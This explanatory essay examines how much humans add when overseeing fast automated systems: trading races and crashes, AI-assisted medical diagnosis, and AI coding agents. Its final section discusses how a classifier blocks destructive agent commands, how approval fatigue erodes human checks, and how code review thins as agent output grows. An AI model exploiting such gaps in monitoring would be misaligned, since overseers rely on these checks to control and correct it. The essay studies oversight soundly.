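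If one of ten equally fast trading firms becomes slightly faster, it can win almost every race to trade. Once the others catch up, each firm is back to winning one race in ten, and all of them have paid for microwave links and specialised chips. Budish, Cramton and Shim considered this spending a waste for society. They estimated that sniping, which means trading on out-of-date quotes before they can be updated, was worth about $75 million a year between S&P 500 futures and a fund tracking the same index, but they could not tell how much sniping there was in the market as a whole.

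Ordinary exchange data omits failed attempts to trade or cancel, so it includes the winner of a race but no evidence that anyone lost. Aquilina and colleagues used Britain's financial regulation law to obtain the London Stock Exchange's full message records, including failures. The records held 2.2 billion messages from 43 trading days in autumn 2015, according to NBER's *The Race to Exploit Stock Price Differences between Exchanges*. The researchers looked for moments when several messages to take or cancel the same offer arrived almost at once and at least one failed.

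They found an average of 537 races a day in each of the hundred largest companies' shares, about one a minute. If messages had arrived at random, two potentially competing messages would have arrived within 500 microseconds (millionths of a second) of each other only about four times a day. The winner most often beat the first loser by 5 to 10 microseconds, and the median margin was 46. In about 4% of races, the message that reached the exchange first lost because of small random delays inside the exchange's computers.

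The average race was worth only about £2, but races cost investors roughly half a basis point of the value they traded outside races, or £5 on a trade of £100,000. Aquilina and colleagues estimated that ending the races would cut the cost of trading by 17%, and that winning them was worth about $5 billion a year in share markets worldwide. The worldwide figure is extrapolated from nine weeks of trading on one exchange more than a decade ago. The results also depend on how close together messages must be to count as a race. When the researchers allowed gaps of up to three milliseconds, the share of volume in races doubled to 44%.

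A person needs about a fifth of a second just to react to a flash on a screen, which is over 4,000 times the median winning margin. A day's races in an average one of these shares last 0.043 seconds in total, so a single human reaction takes nearly five times as long. A human overseer accounted for half the delay in Gwern's example, but here she would account for practically all of it.

Slower traders lose money in these races even if they never try to win one. The six fastest firms won 82% of the races, while everyone else supplied 58% of the offers that the winners took. The fast firms have all made the same simple calculation and compete only to act on it first, so the results are not evidence that programs judge the value of a company better than people do.

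### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight lost more than $460 million on the morning of 1 August 2012, through an error that its own staff had made and then had 45 minutes to stop. The SEC's order gives the sequence. (Knight accepted it without admitting or denying the findings.)

SMARS ran on eight servers and still contained the code for Power Peg, a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005 Knight moved the part of the code that signalled to Power Peg that an order was complete, and did not test whether Power Peg still worked. In July 2012 a technician installed new software on seven of the servers and missed the eighth. The new software reused the switch that had once turned Power Peg on. When the market opened on 1 August, orders reaching the eighth server started the old code, which kept sending child orders because it no longer received the signal that the parent orders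 had been filled.

SMARS made about four million trades in 154 companies' shares from 212 customer orders. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy, and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it did not own.

Knight's staff had several chances to notice the problem. From about 8:01, its system sent them 97 e-mails containing the error "Power Peg disabled", but Knight had not designed these messages as alerts and staff generally didn't read them. When trading began at 9:30, senior staff saw a large position building up in an account with a $2 million limit. Their monitoring screen did not show the limit or sound an alarm, and it lagged during heavy trading. The account also held positions from several sources, so they could not quickly tell where the growing position was coming from.

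The technology team looked for the fault while SMARS continued to trade. They removed the new software from the seven servers where it was working, which started the old code on those as well. Knight had no automatic stop for SMARS and no procedure for when staff should disconnect it.

This was close to nominal oversight. Knight's staff had full authority over the program but lacked the information to use it well. Unlike the firms racing in London, they had enough time to act. An instruction to disconnect SMARS before looking for the fault would have helped them more than faster reactions. The loss averaged about $10 million a minute, so if it built up evenly, disconnecting SMARS after five minutes would have limited it to about $50 million.

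It is less clear that competition had removed the checks. The SEC approved the NYSE trading programme only four weeks before it began, which may have rushed Knight's preparations, but the SEC did not blame haste or cost in its order. One of Knight's trading groups already had a system that automatically shut down some strategies when losses passed a limit. The SEC thought a second technician could have prevented the event by checking the installation, which would have cost almost nothing. Ten months earlier, Knight had lost nearly $7.5 million when a trading desk used test data by mistake. It fixed that fault without checking whether its other systems could also send wrong orders.

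### The Flash Crash

In the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and recovered within about half an hour. Staff of the CFTC and SEC, which regulate futures and shares, wrote the official account, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) summarizes it at length.

Markets were already falling that day on news of the European debt crisis. At 2:32 p.m., a large mutual-fund company began selling 75,000 E-Mini contracts (S&P 500 futures) worth about $4.1 billion. In an earlier sale of at least this size, the company had combined manual trading with algorithms that took account of price and time, and selling the first 75,000 contracts had taken more than five hours. This time it used an algorithm that aimed for 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price, and the sale took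 20 minutes.

High-frequency traders, whose programs trade very quickly and seldom hold much for long, bought some of the contracts and soon began selling them. Their trades made up much of the volume, and the selling algorithm sold faster as volume rose. In the 14 seconds from 2:45:13, high-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings. The price fell more than 5% in four and a half minutes. At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at CME paused trading in the E-Mini for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and soon began to rise.

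The five-second pause was too short for a person to find out why the market was collapsing. It probably helped by letting buy orders arrive and giving programs time to reset, so the E-Mini's recovery is weak evidence for the value of human judgment.

In individual shares, people did get time to think, and the market got worse for a while. Many firms had programmed their systems to stop after a sudden price move so that staff could assess it. The staff had to decide whether the prices were errors, how much risk they could bear, and whether the exchanges would later cancel trades. Some feared that a catastrophe had happened that they had not yet heard about. Many firms offered to buy and sell fewer shares, or withdrew. Others went back to trading by hand, but they could not keep up with a nearly tenfold rise in volume and had to trade only some of the shares.

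With so few buyers and sellers left, orders traded at placeholder prices, which dealers post only because a rule requires them to always quote a price. Some shares traded at a penny and others at $100,000. More than 20,000 trades were made at prices at least 60% away from those of a few minutes earlier, and after the close the exchanges agreed to cancel them. By about three o'clock, people had checked their data, buyers had returned and most prices were back to normal.

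Each firm's pause was a sensible human check, but so many firms paused at once that those still trading had hardly anybody to trade with. A market-wide pause avoids this because nobody can trade at an absurd price while others are thinking.

### When the New York floor closed

By 2020 most exchanges had no floor traders left, but the NYSE still used them alongside its computers. On 23 March, after two people there tested positive for COVID-19, it closed the floor and continued trading electronically. It had never done this before, since earlier closures had stopped all trading on the exchange. The 2020 closure gave economists a rare chance to see what a market loses without its floor traders.

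Brogaard, Ringgenberg and Roesch (2025), in *Does Floor Trading Matter?*, compared changes in market quality for shares affected by the floor's closure with changes for a control group over the same period. This comparison removes the effects of the pandemic as long as they were similar in both groups. Without the floor, the gap between buying and selling prices widened and pricing errors grew. A University at Buffalo press release, *Not so fast, robots*, reports that pricing errors rose by 2–6%, which would turn a 10-cent error into one of at most 10.6 cents. The study cannot support the release's subtitle, "Humans are still the best stock traders", because it measured the quality of a market that used both people and machines and did not compare their trading results.

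Roesch offers two explanations in the release. The floor lets people pass on information in a way that electronic trading cannot, and customers can give brokers some freedom to decide how to trade for them. Both are plausible. A broker who hears that a large buyer is waiting has the kind of extra information that helped the better bail judges improve on their algorithm. The floor later partially reopened in two different stages, which the study compared to look for the cause. It concluded that meeting in person helps traders share information.

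Hu and Murphy (2020), in *Vestigial Tails?*, found that the NYSE's closing auction, by contrast, improved when the floor closed. The exchange collects orders during the day and matches them at a single price at four o'clock. At the time, most traders had to submit their orders by 3:50, but floor brokers could enter, change or cancel a special type of order until ten seconds before the close. With the floor closed, the gap at 3:55 between the exchange's published provisional price and the final price fell by about 31%, and the share of the final volume already matched by then rose from 56% to 84%. These changes are relative to Nasdaq, a rival exchange with fully electronic auctions, and they disappeared when the NYSE floor reopened on 26 May.

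Part of this improvement is almost automatic, because a provisional price is more accurate when nobody can place late orders. Hu and Murphy's evidence on final prices is more informative. If an auction pushes a price too far, the price tends to come back the next morning. Before the pandemic, about two-thirds of the closing auction's price moves reversed overnight on the NYSE, compared with one-third on Nasdaq. A later version of the paper, Hu and Murphy (2021), reports that evidence from the floor closure supports the view that the auction's design causes these reversals.

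The two studies are compatible because one covers trading during the day and the other covers the close. But the closure removed the brokers' privileges as well as the brokers, so it is hard to attribute the daytime damage to the loss of human judgment. Hu and Murphy suggest that the privileges at the close may partly subsidise firms that must also quote narrow gaps between buying and selling prices during the day. If they are right, some of the damage in March 2020 may have come from losing the subsidy. A cleaner test would keep the brokers on the floor and let every trader submit the same late orders electronically.

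The floor's survival is not good evidence of its value either. A customer who wants to change a closing order at 3:58 has to use a floor broker, however good or bad the broker's judgment is, much as correspondence chess requires a person behind every move. The NYSE also has a financial reason to keep the arrangement. Hu and Murphy estimate that fees for these orders brought in an extra $52–101 million in 2018. The exchange did not lose much market share while the floor was closed, according to Lincoln Daily News' *Will U.S. exchange trading floors still be relevant post-coronavirus?*, but this is weak evidence that customers hardly missed the brokers. Nearly all closing orders go to the exchange that lists the share, so many customers had nowhere else to take them.

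Brogaard and colleagues probably found that people add something to the daytime market. Their contribution seems small, and nobody has yet fully separated it from the effects of the rules that protect it.

### Limits, halts and auctions

The simplest safeguard is a limit that a program checks before each order leaves the firm. The US market access rule, adopted in November 2010, requires brokers to have controls that block orders above preset credit or capital limits and orders that look mistaken or duplicated. People decide in advance how much the firm can afford to lose, and the program enforces that decision at machine speed. A working limit would have stopped Knight's SMARS system early, but the firm had not connected its $2 million limit to anything that could block an order.

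The rule was already in force when Knight failed, and the firm's compliance staff had concluded that Knight satisfied it. The rule requires the chief executive to certify the controls every year. Knight's chief executive signed a certificate in March 2012 without noticing that its wording did not confirm what the rule required. Eight senior employees had signed similar statements with much the same mistake. The SEC (2013) fined Knight $12 million in its first enforcement action under the rule. People who can no longer judge individual trades can still judge limits and certificates, but they can also approve these carelessly.

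A kill switch cancels a firm's orders or disconnects its program. It carries out a human decision immediately but does not help anyone decide faster, so it works best with an automatic trigger or a clear rule about when to use it.

After the Flash Crash, American exchanges began testing a circuit breaker that stops trading in a share for five minutes if its price has moved 10% in the previous five. That gives a person enough time to check the news and the firm's data, though perhaps not to understand a real crisis. Advisers to the regulators thought that CME's five-second pause had worked well but might be too short after major news, according to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*. SEC staff also considered blocking only trades outside a set price band, which would prevent absurd prices but give people no time to think because trading would continue within the band.

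Speed bumps and frequent batch auctions target the race for speed itself. A speed bump delays messages very briefly. If it delays all of them equally, they arrive in the same order as before and the same firm wins. To protect an offer whose price is out of date, the exchange has to let cancellations through first or update the offer's price during the delay. Several exchanges have proposed speed bumps, but Aquilina and colleagues found no broad agreement among regulators on whether to intervene.

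In a frequent batch auction, the exchange collects orders for a short interval and then matches them all at one price. Suppose it does this every tenth of a second, and the London offer at £10.00 becomes stale. The firm that made the offer will usually have time to cancel it. If it doesn't, the snipers have to outbid each other in the same batch, which pushes the price towards £10.03 and removes most of their profit. A lead of ten microseconds helps only when the news arrives in the last ten microseconds of the interval, which happens one time in 10,000. Budish, Cramton and Shim favoured this kind of change because it keeps the useful parts of automated trading and removes the reason to spend money on tiny gains in speed.

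| Remedy | What it does | Does a person get time to act? |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-trade limit | Blocks orders beyond a preset size or risk | Not during trading, but people set the limit beforehand |
| Kill switch | Cancels orders or disconnects a program | No, it only carries out a decision quickly |
| Five-second pause | Stops trading in one market | Hardly any |
| Five-minute circuit breaker | Stops trading in one share on all American exchanges | Yes |
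| Price band | Blocks trades at extreme prices | No |
| Speed bump | Delays some or all messages very slightly | No |
| Frequent batch auction | Matches collected orders at one price | Not at a tenth of a second |

A batch auction could run slowly enough for people to take part, and the closing auction already does. Its volume grew by about 150% between 2012 and 2020, to more than a tenth of all trading. Much of that growth came from funds that need the closing price, so it doesn't show that investors prefer human traders. Hu and Murphy's results suggest that such an auction works better when everyone has the same deadline than when a few people on the floor can change their orders after everyone else's deadline.

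## Medical diagnosis: doctors, AI and both together

In trading, a human reaction can be thousands of times too slow. Most diagnoses can wait minutes or days, so a doctor who improves them is usually worth the delay. Medicine also has randomised experiments that compare doctors working alone with doctors using AI, and some also test the AI alone.

### Better than the person, or better than both

The broadest evidence covers medicine along with other fields. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, which gave 370 comparisons of people alone, AI alone and the two combined. The experiments used different scales, so the researchers expressed each difference in standard deviations, a measure of how much results typically vary.

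On average, people and AI working together did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations. They did worse than the better of the two working alone by 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39).

In one of the experiments, people asked to spot fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time, the AI was right 73% of the time, and people who saw the AI's answers were right 69% of the time. Seeing the AI's answers raised people's accuracy by 14 points, but they were still four points less accurate than the AI alone. A hospital that must have a doctor sign every report only needs to know whether the AI helps the doctor. A hospital without that duty has to compare the doctor and AI together with the AI alone to find out whether it would lose anything by removing the doctor.

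The average also combines two opposite results. The combination beat both people and the AI by 0.46 standard deviations where people were stronger alone, but fell short of the AI by 0.54 where the AI was stronger. In a bird-identification task from the same set of experiments as the hotel reviews, people scored 81%, the AI 73% and the combination 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task also know better when to trust the machine. Their explanation is a guess, but it fits the seven clinical studies that Campagner and colleagues analysed, where the final diagnoses beat the machine only when the unaided doctors did too.

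In more than 95% of the systems, a person saw the AI's output and then made the final decision. Only three experiments gave people and AI separate parts of the task in advance. Their average result was positive, but three are too few to show much.

A later synthesis of studies on generative AI found the same pattern. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier set. People working with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, but worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI, by 0.35. Only 171 of the comparisons, about 9%, included the AI alone, so most of this research can't show whether the person was needed. AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers. The researchers checked samples of 30 papers at each stage, so some of the data may be wrong.

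*Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-assisted radiology assessment of cancer* pools 23 studies. With AI, clinicians' sensitivity (the share of cancers they found) rose from 66% to 79%, and their specificity (the share of cancer-free patients they correctly cleared) rose from 82% to 87%. The overall improvement was not statistically significant, and the paper compared AI-assisted clinicians only with unaided ones.

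### Radiologists who counted the same evidence twice

An experiment on chest X-rays gives the most detailed account of why doctors gain so little from good AI. For *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) recruited 227 professional radiologists, most of them through companies that read scans remotely for American hospitals. The radiologists judged past cases from a set of 324 Stanford patients using the X-ray alone, the X-ray with the AI's probabilities, the X-ray with the patient's clinical history, or all three. In one version of the experiment, they judged the same patients under all four conditions, at least two weeks apart.

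Few chest diseases have a definitive test, so the researchers used the average opinion of five experienced chest specialists as the right answer. The experiment therefore measured agreement with these specialists, who, unlike the AI, had seen the clinical history.

Even so, the AI alone was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Seeing the AI's probabilities moved the radiologists' estimates towards them but did not make those estimates more accurate on average. Seeing the clinical history reduced the radiologists' average error by 4%. The radiologists therefore had useful information that the AI lacked, as the better bail judges did, but they combined it badly with the AI's predictions.

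They made two mistakes, which a simple model of their behaviour separates. It works in log-odds, the logarithm of the probability that a disease is present divided by the probability that it is absent:

Log-odds after seeing the AI = *d* × the radiologist's own log-odds + *b* × the AI's evidence

A radiologist who combined the information perfectly would give full weight to her own reading (*d* = 1) and to the AI's evidence (*b* = 1), and would count only the evidence that the AI added to her own reading. The version that best fitted the data had *d* = 0.88 and *b* = 0.26, so the radiologists gave the AI less than a third of the weight they gave themselves. They also treated its prediction as independent of their own, although both came from the same X-ray.

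Suppose that 10% of patients have a disease and the AI estimates a 30% chance that this patient has it. On its own, that is evidence for the disease, because 30% is well above the usual rate. A radiologist who thinks the chance is 50% would therefore raise her estimate, to about 59% with the weights above. But the AI's estimate is based on the same image she read and is lower than hers, which may well be a reason for her to lower her estimate instead.

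In 22.5% of assessments, treating the AI as independent pointed the radiologist in the wrong direction, and her average error grew by 4.2 percentage points when she saw the AI's prediction. In another 25.1%, she moved in the right direction but not too far, and her error shrank by 9.5 points. In the remaining assessments she risked overreacting, and her error grew by 3.2 points. These effects almost exactly cancel when weighted by their frequency.

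Agarwal and colleagues conclude that the AI should sort the cases, decide some of them alone and send most of the others to a radiologist who does not see its prediction. They worked out the best policy for one finding, cloudy areas in the lung, assuming a radiologist costs $10 a case. If a missed diagnosis costs less than $100, the AI should decide almost every case. However high that cost rises, radiologists should take part in no more than about 51% of cases, mostly without the AI's help. If radiologists combined the evidence correctly, the best policy would have them work together with the AI on many more cases.

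This conclusion seems sound for the radiologists and software in the experiment. But the policy considers one finding at a time, and a real X-ray can show several. The algorithm dates from 2019, and a better one would probably handle more of the cases. Better training might make radiologists and AI working together more useful. Radiologists might also judge differently once they knew the AI had removed the easy cases.

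Some evidence suggests that training could help. Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, reanalysed the same data using all 15 findings for which the AI gave predictions. Average accuracy was 90.1% without the AI and 90.6% with it. Among equally accurate radiologists, those whose confidence matched their accuracy more closely gained more from the AI. The study can't show that teaching people to judge their own accuracy would produce the same gain. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), an experiment on AI recommendations, also found that people gave the AI too little weight, so the problem is not limited to radiologists.

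### Trials with language models

A language model can discuss a whole case, which might make its advice easier to use than a bare probability. In the best-known trial, by Goh and colleagues in 2024, 50 physicians spent an hour on written cases, using their usual reference sources either with or without GPT-4. As *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* recounts, the median scores for diagnostic reasoning were 76% with the model and 74% without it. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians who worked without it.

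The trial was small, and *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* gives a confidence interval for the model's benefit from a loss of four points to a gain of eight. The comparison with GPT-4 alone was exploratory. The same review describes a second trial, in which 92 physicians decided how to manage patients instead of diagnosing them. GPT-4 raised their scores by 6.5 points, though they spent about two minutes longer on each case.

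Changing how the doctor and the model exchange opinions seems to help. *From Tool to Teammate* reports a trial with 70 clinicians in which the clinician and a customised GPT system each assessed the case independently. The system then summarised where they agreed and disagreed and commented on both views. Clinicians scored 85% when they saw the AI's opinion first and 82% when they gave their own first, compared with 75% using conventional sources. The AI alone scored 90%. Its lead over the clinicians it had helped was not statistically significant, but there was no sign that they did better than the AI alone.

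The form of the advice matters too. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, a randomised experiment with radiologists, compared three kinds of output: a bare diagnosis, a comparison of possible diagnoses, and a step-by-step explanation of the model's reasoning. The step-by-step explanation helped most, improving accuracy by 12.2% over no AI support. Explanations made no significant difference in the 2024 meta-analysis, but most of its experiments used older kinds of AI that could not give a reasoned explanation in words.

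These results may understate what doctors add in a clinic, because the test cases came with the facts already chosen and written down. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes that primary care doctors often face vague symptoms and have few tests at hand, so part of their skill is deciding what to ask. But GPT-4 dates from 2023, and newer models would probably do better alone.

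### Breast screening with fewer readers

In standard European breast screening, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the Swedish MASAI trial, an AI first scored each mammogram for cancer risk. Those scoring 1 to 9 went to one radiologist and those with the top score of 10 went to two, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*. The AI also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists to examine.

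The trial enrolled more than 100,000 women between April 2021 and December 2022 and randomly assigned them to this system or to standard double reading. The main question was whether this system would lead to more interval cancers (cancers found between screenings). *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results. The figures below come from a position paper, *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, and from summaries by HealthDay (2026) and Epocrates.

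| Result | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%. If this figure counts individual readings, 100 women needed about 112 readings instead of 200, so nearly nine in ten had only one reader.

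The trial gives good evidence that removing most second readings did no harm, but weaker evidence that the new system prevents later cancers. The two rates correspond to about 82 and 93 interval cancers, a difference of about 11, and chance alone would typically produce a difference of about 13. The system found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but there were only 0.2 fewer interval cancers per 1,000. Most of the extra cancers would therefore have been found at a later screening or, in some women, never caused trouble. The position paper takes a more favourable view of the extra detections, because most were small, invasive tumours that had not reached the lymph nodes.

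MASAI did not test the AI without a radiologist, so it can't show how much the remaining reader contributed. There is some reason to be cautious about removing that reader. *Performance across different versions* compared two versions of a commercial screening program and found that each gave the top score to only about 45% of interval cancers, so under MASAI's rule more than half would have had a single reader. The newer version gave the top score to more of the cancers found at screening, 93.5% instead of 87.1%, but was no better on interval cancers.

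Another Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, used AI as an extra check on two radiologists, who read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result. Cases with a high AI score went to a joint discussion even if neither radiologist had noticed anything. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that this worked better than double reading alone. This method avoids the double-counting problem because the radiologists form their opinions first, but two radiologists must still read every mammogram.

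A few systems make some diagnoses without a doctor. In 2018 the FDA, the American regulator, authorised IDx-DR, which checks retinal photographs for diabetic eye disease. A clinic without an eye specialist can take the photographs, and the software decides whether to refer the patient to one. In Europe, ChestLink was approved in 2022 to report chest X-rays on its own when it classifies them as normal with high confidence. It leaves the rest to radiologists, a division of work much like the one Agarwal and colleagues recommend. Both systems compete without human involvement, but only on narrow tasks.

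### Do doctors lose the skill?

Doctors who read only the difficult cases still need to be good at reading them. The most worrying evidence that using AI can weaken doctors' skills comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel with a camera and AI can highlight possible growths on the screen. In 2025 Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies that Polish doctors performed without AI before and after their centres introduced it. The share that found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning.

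The study does not prove that using AI made the doctors worse. It was observational and compared different patients at different times, so a change in the patients or in the doctors' workload could explain some of the fall.

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) tried to measure the effect more directly in a Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*. They followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. Among the less experienced doctors, the share of examinations that found a growth of at least five millimetres was 31.9% before AI, 39.5% with it and 36.3% after its removal. After adjusting for differences between patients, the researchers found no significant change from the first period to the last. The experienced doctors' rates were 28.3%, 26.7% and 27.2%, so AI did not noticeably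 help them or leave them worse afterwards.

This is reassuring but doesn't rule out a loss like the Polish one. The confidence interval for the experienced doctors is compatible with a fall from 28% to about 23%. Three of the seven less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last period. All the doctors also went through the periods in the same order, so changes over time could have hidden an effect.

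Both studies also concern doctors who had learned without AI. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) looked back at the later, independent work of six doctors and found better results among those who had trained with AI. Six doctors are too few for a firm conclusion, but AI may teach beginners what to look for even if it lets experts become careless.

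### What keeps doctors in, and what pushes them out

In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said, "We should stop training radiologists now," because he expected deep learning to surpass them within five years. In the chest X-ray experiment, an algorithm from 2019 outperformed most of the radiologists on the findings tested. Yet Lund University says breast radiologists are in short supply.

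Part of the reason is legal. Countries generally reserve diagnosis for licensed practitioners, and regulators approve each medical device for a stated use. Agarwal and colleagues note that the tools the FDA has approved for clinical decisions usually support a doctor rather than act alone. Germany's breast-screening programme requires two radiologists to read each mammogram independently, according to *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*. Like the rules of correspondence chess, this requirement keeps people in the decision whether or not they improve it.

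Liability gives hospitals another reason to keep a doctor. There is a familiar way to decide who is responsible for a mistake in a report signed by a doctor, but it is less clear whether the hospital or the manufacturer should pay when a machine makes the diagnosis alone. Liability can also distort the doctor's judgment. Dismissing an AI warning leaves a record that a patient's lawyer could use, so she may find it safer to agree. Agarwal and colleagues checked whether radiologists only raised their estimates of the chance of disease after seeing the AI's, as they might if they feared missing a case. They found that radiologists also lowered their estimates when the AI rated disease very unlikely.

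The effect of payment depends on what the insurer or hospital pays for. If an insurer pays only for a doctor's reading, a hospital gains little by leaving the doctor out. Paying doctors for each case they read gives them a reason to work fast. The remote-reading companies in the experiment paid this way, and the AI made their radiologists about 4% slower, so weighing its advice carefully would have cost the radiologists a little money.

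Patients may also want a doctor involved, as Bainbridge expected the public to want a human involved in high-risk systems generally. But a patient who wants a doctor to explain a diagnosis and discuss treatment may not mind if software read the scan, particularly if the alternative is a long wait.

Staff shortages seem to be the strongest pressure to use fewer doctors. In Germany, the workload will grow as older and younger women become eligible for screening, and *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* reports that several countries already struggle to sustain double reading. The MASAI researchers cited staff shortages as a reason to adopt their system, according to ecancer. A programme that can't find a second reader has to delay screening or do without one. Shortages therefore have a similar effect to the competition between trading firms, although a public screening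 programme doesn't lose its patients to a faster rival.

Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed nearly 400 radiologists and more than 100,000 scans in an American hospital system during the introduction of an AI that looks for blood clots in the lungs. The radiologists rejected 30% of the clots it flagged at first and 12% by the second year. The number of scans each radiologist read per month nearly doubled, while the time per scan stayed about the same and patient mortality did not change.

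The radiologists may have learned that the AI was usually right, or they may have become too busy to argue with it. Stable reading times count somewhat against the second explanation. Mortality is too crude to distinguish between the two, since most patients would survive an occasional mistaken reading. The hospital could find out by having specialists re-read a random sample of the flagged scans. If the radiologists were still rejecting most of the false alarms in the second year, the fall from 30% to 12% would mean they had learned when to trust the AI.

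## Software and AI research: who still checks the work

Software companies have long had a colleague read a programmer's change before it goes into the shared code, much as a second reader checks a mammogram. The colleague may ask for corrections. AI agents now write many of these changes, often faster than colleagues can read them.

A coding agent is a language model connected to tools for reading files, editing them and running commands. A programmer describes a task, such as fixing a bug in a payment page. The agent searches the code, often proposes a plan, makes an edit, runs tests and uses the results to choose its next step. The finished work usually becomes a pull request, which is a request to merge a set of changes into the main code.

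The programmer can reject the agent's plan, block one of its commands or interrupt it while it works. A reviewer can then comment on the pull request, approve it or reject it. If a merged change causes trouble, the team can revert it by making another change that undoes it.

### Approving commands

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, originally asked the user before it ran a command or modified a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the resulting "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Other users turned the prompts off, and Anthropic says a quarter of interactive sessions now begin with them bypassed.

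The new default replaces the prompts with a classifier, a separate program that checks each action and blocks those that look irreversible or destructive, or that reach outside the user's environment. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the agent goes back to asking the user. In October the company announced the same default for most of its other Claude apps.

Anthropic supports the change with an experiment on 1,053 paid testers, who did coding tasks without knowing which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 143 times (13.6%), while the classifier blocked it 937 times (89%). Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts.

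The testers would also have added little to the classifier. They caught six of the 116 commands it missed, so requiring approval from both would have raised the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%, while interrupting the user for every command. However, this is a company's test of its own product, and the testers were not working on their own code, so a mistake would have done them little harm. Anthropic also gives no figure from the experiment for safe commands that the classifier blocked by mistake.

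Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents, but only 3% of its requests to carry out a single action. A plan is probably easier to judge because it describes the intended work in terms the user cares about. But a user who has approved a plan still doesn't know whether the agent followed it.

Anthropic's earlier study found that experienced users approve less and interrupt more. New users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, The Decoder reports. According to Blockchain News, that share is over 40% for people who have used it for 750 sessions, and interruptions rose from about 5% of turns to 9%. Experienced users may have more reason to interrupt because they no longer stop bad actions at an approval prompt.

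### When output doubles

Reviewing finished work takes longer than approving a command, and the time available sets a simple limit:

Time per change = reviewers' total hours ÷ number of changes

Suppose a team's reviewers have 40 hours a week between them to review 80 changes, or half an hour for each. If agents double the number of changes to 160, the reviewers can spend fifteen minutes on each. If they still spend half an hour, they fall behind by 80 changes a week, and after ten weeks the queue holds 800 changes, or ten weeks of work. The team can avoid both outcomes by finding more reviewers, letting a machine review some changes, or merging some that nobody has read.

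Amdahl's law also applies here, with the reviewer as the slow step. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review became Anthropic's bottleneck as Claude produced more code.

### The company with a "2×" target

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set its engineers the goal of using AI to double their productivity within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) used the company's records to follow 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

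| Measure | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Share on which a human reviewer wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Share that an AI system reviewed | 19% | 84% |

Output reached 2.09 times its baseline. The researchers compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI with colleagues' output in the same months, and cautiously attributed a 1.46-fold increase to the tools. The exact effect is uncertain because developers chose when to adopt them. The developers don't seem to have met the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces, because the median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines.

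More people were also contributing code, so the company's total pull requests grew 3.1 times. The number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times, which doubled the load on each.

The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month both before and after the target, so it would be wrong to conclude that reviewers became lazy. The table's percentages, multiplied by the growth in volume, imply that the total number of pull requests with a human comment rose by about two-thirds, slightly faster than the number of reviewers. Reviewers' extra work was mostly approvals without a comment, which roughly doubled for the median reviewer. The number of pull requests that no person reviewed grew about ninefold, from 11% of the original volume to 32% of a volume three times as large.

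The company made part of this change deliberately. Late in the period it began sending pull requests through AI review and automatic approval. Its target counted merged changes and set no minimum for review, so a team that reviewed less could come closer to meeting it.

The share of pull requests that developers merged fell slightly, from 91% to 85%, and the share that were reverts also fell slightly. The fall in reverts is fairly good evidence that the thinner review did not let through a lot of obviously broken code, because reverts should have risen if it had.

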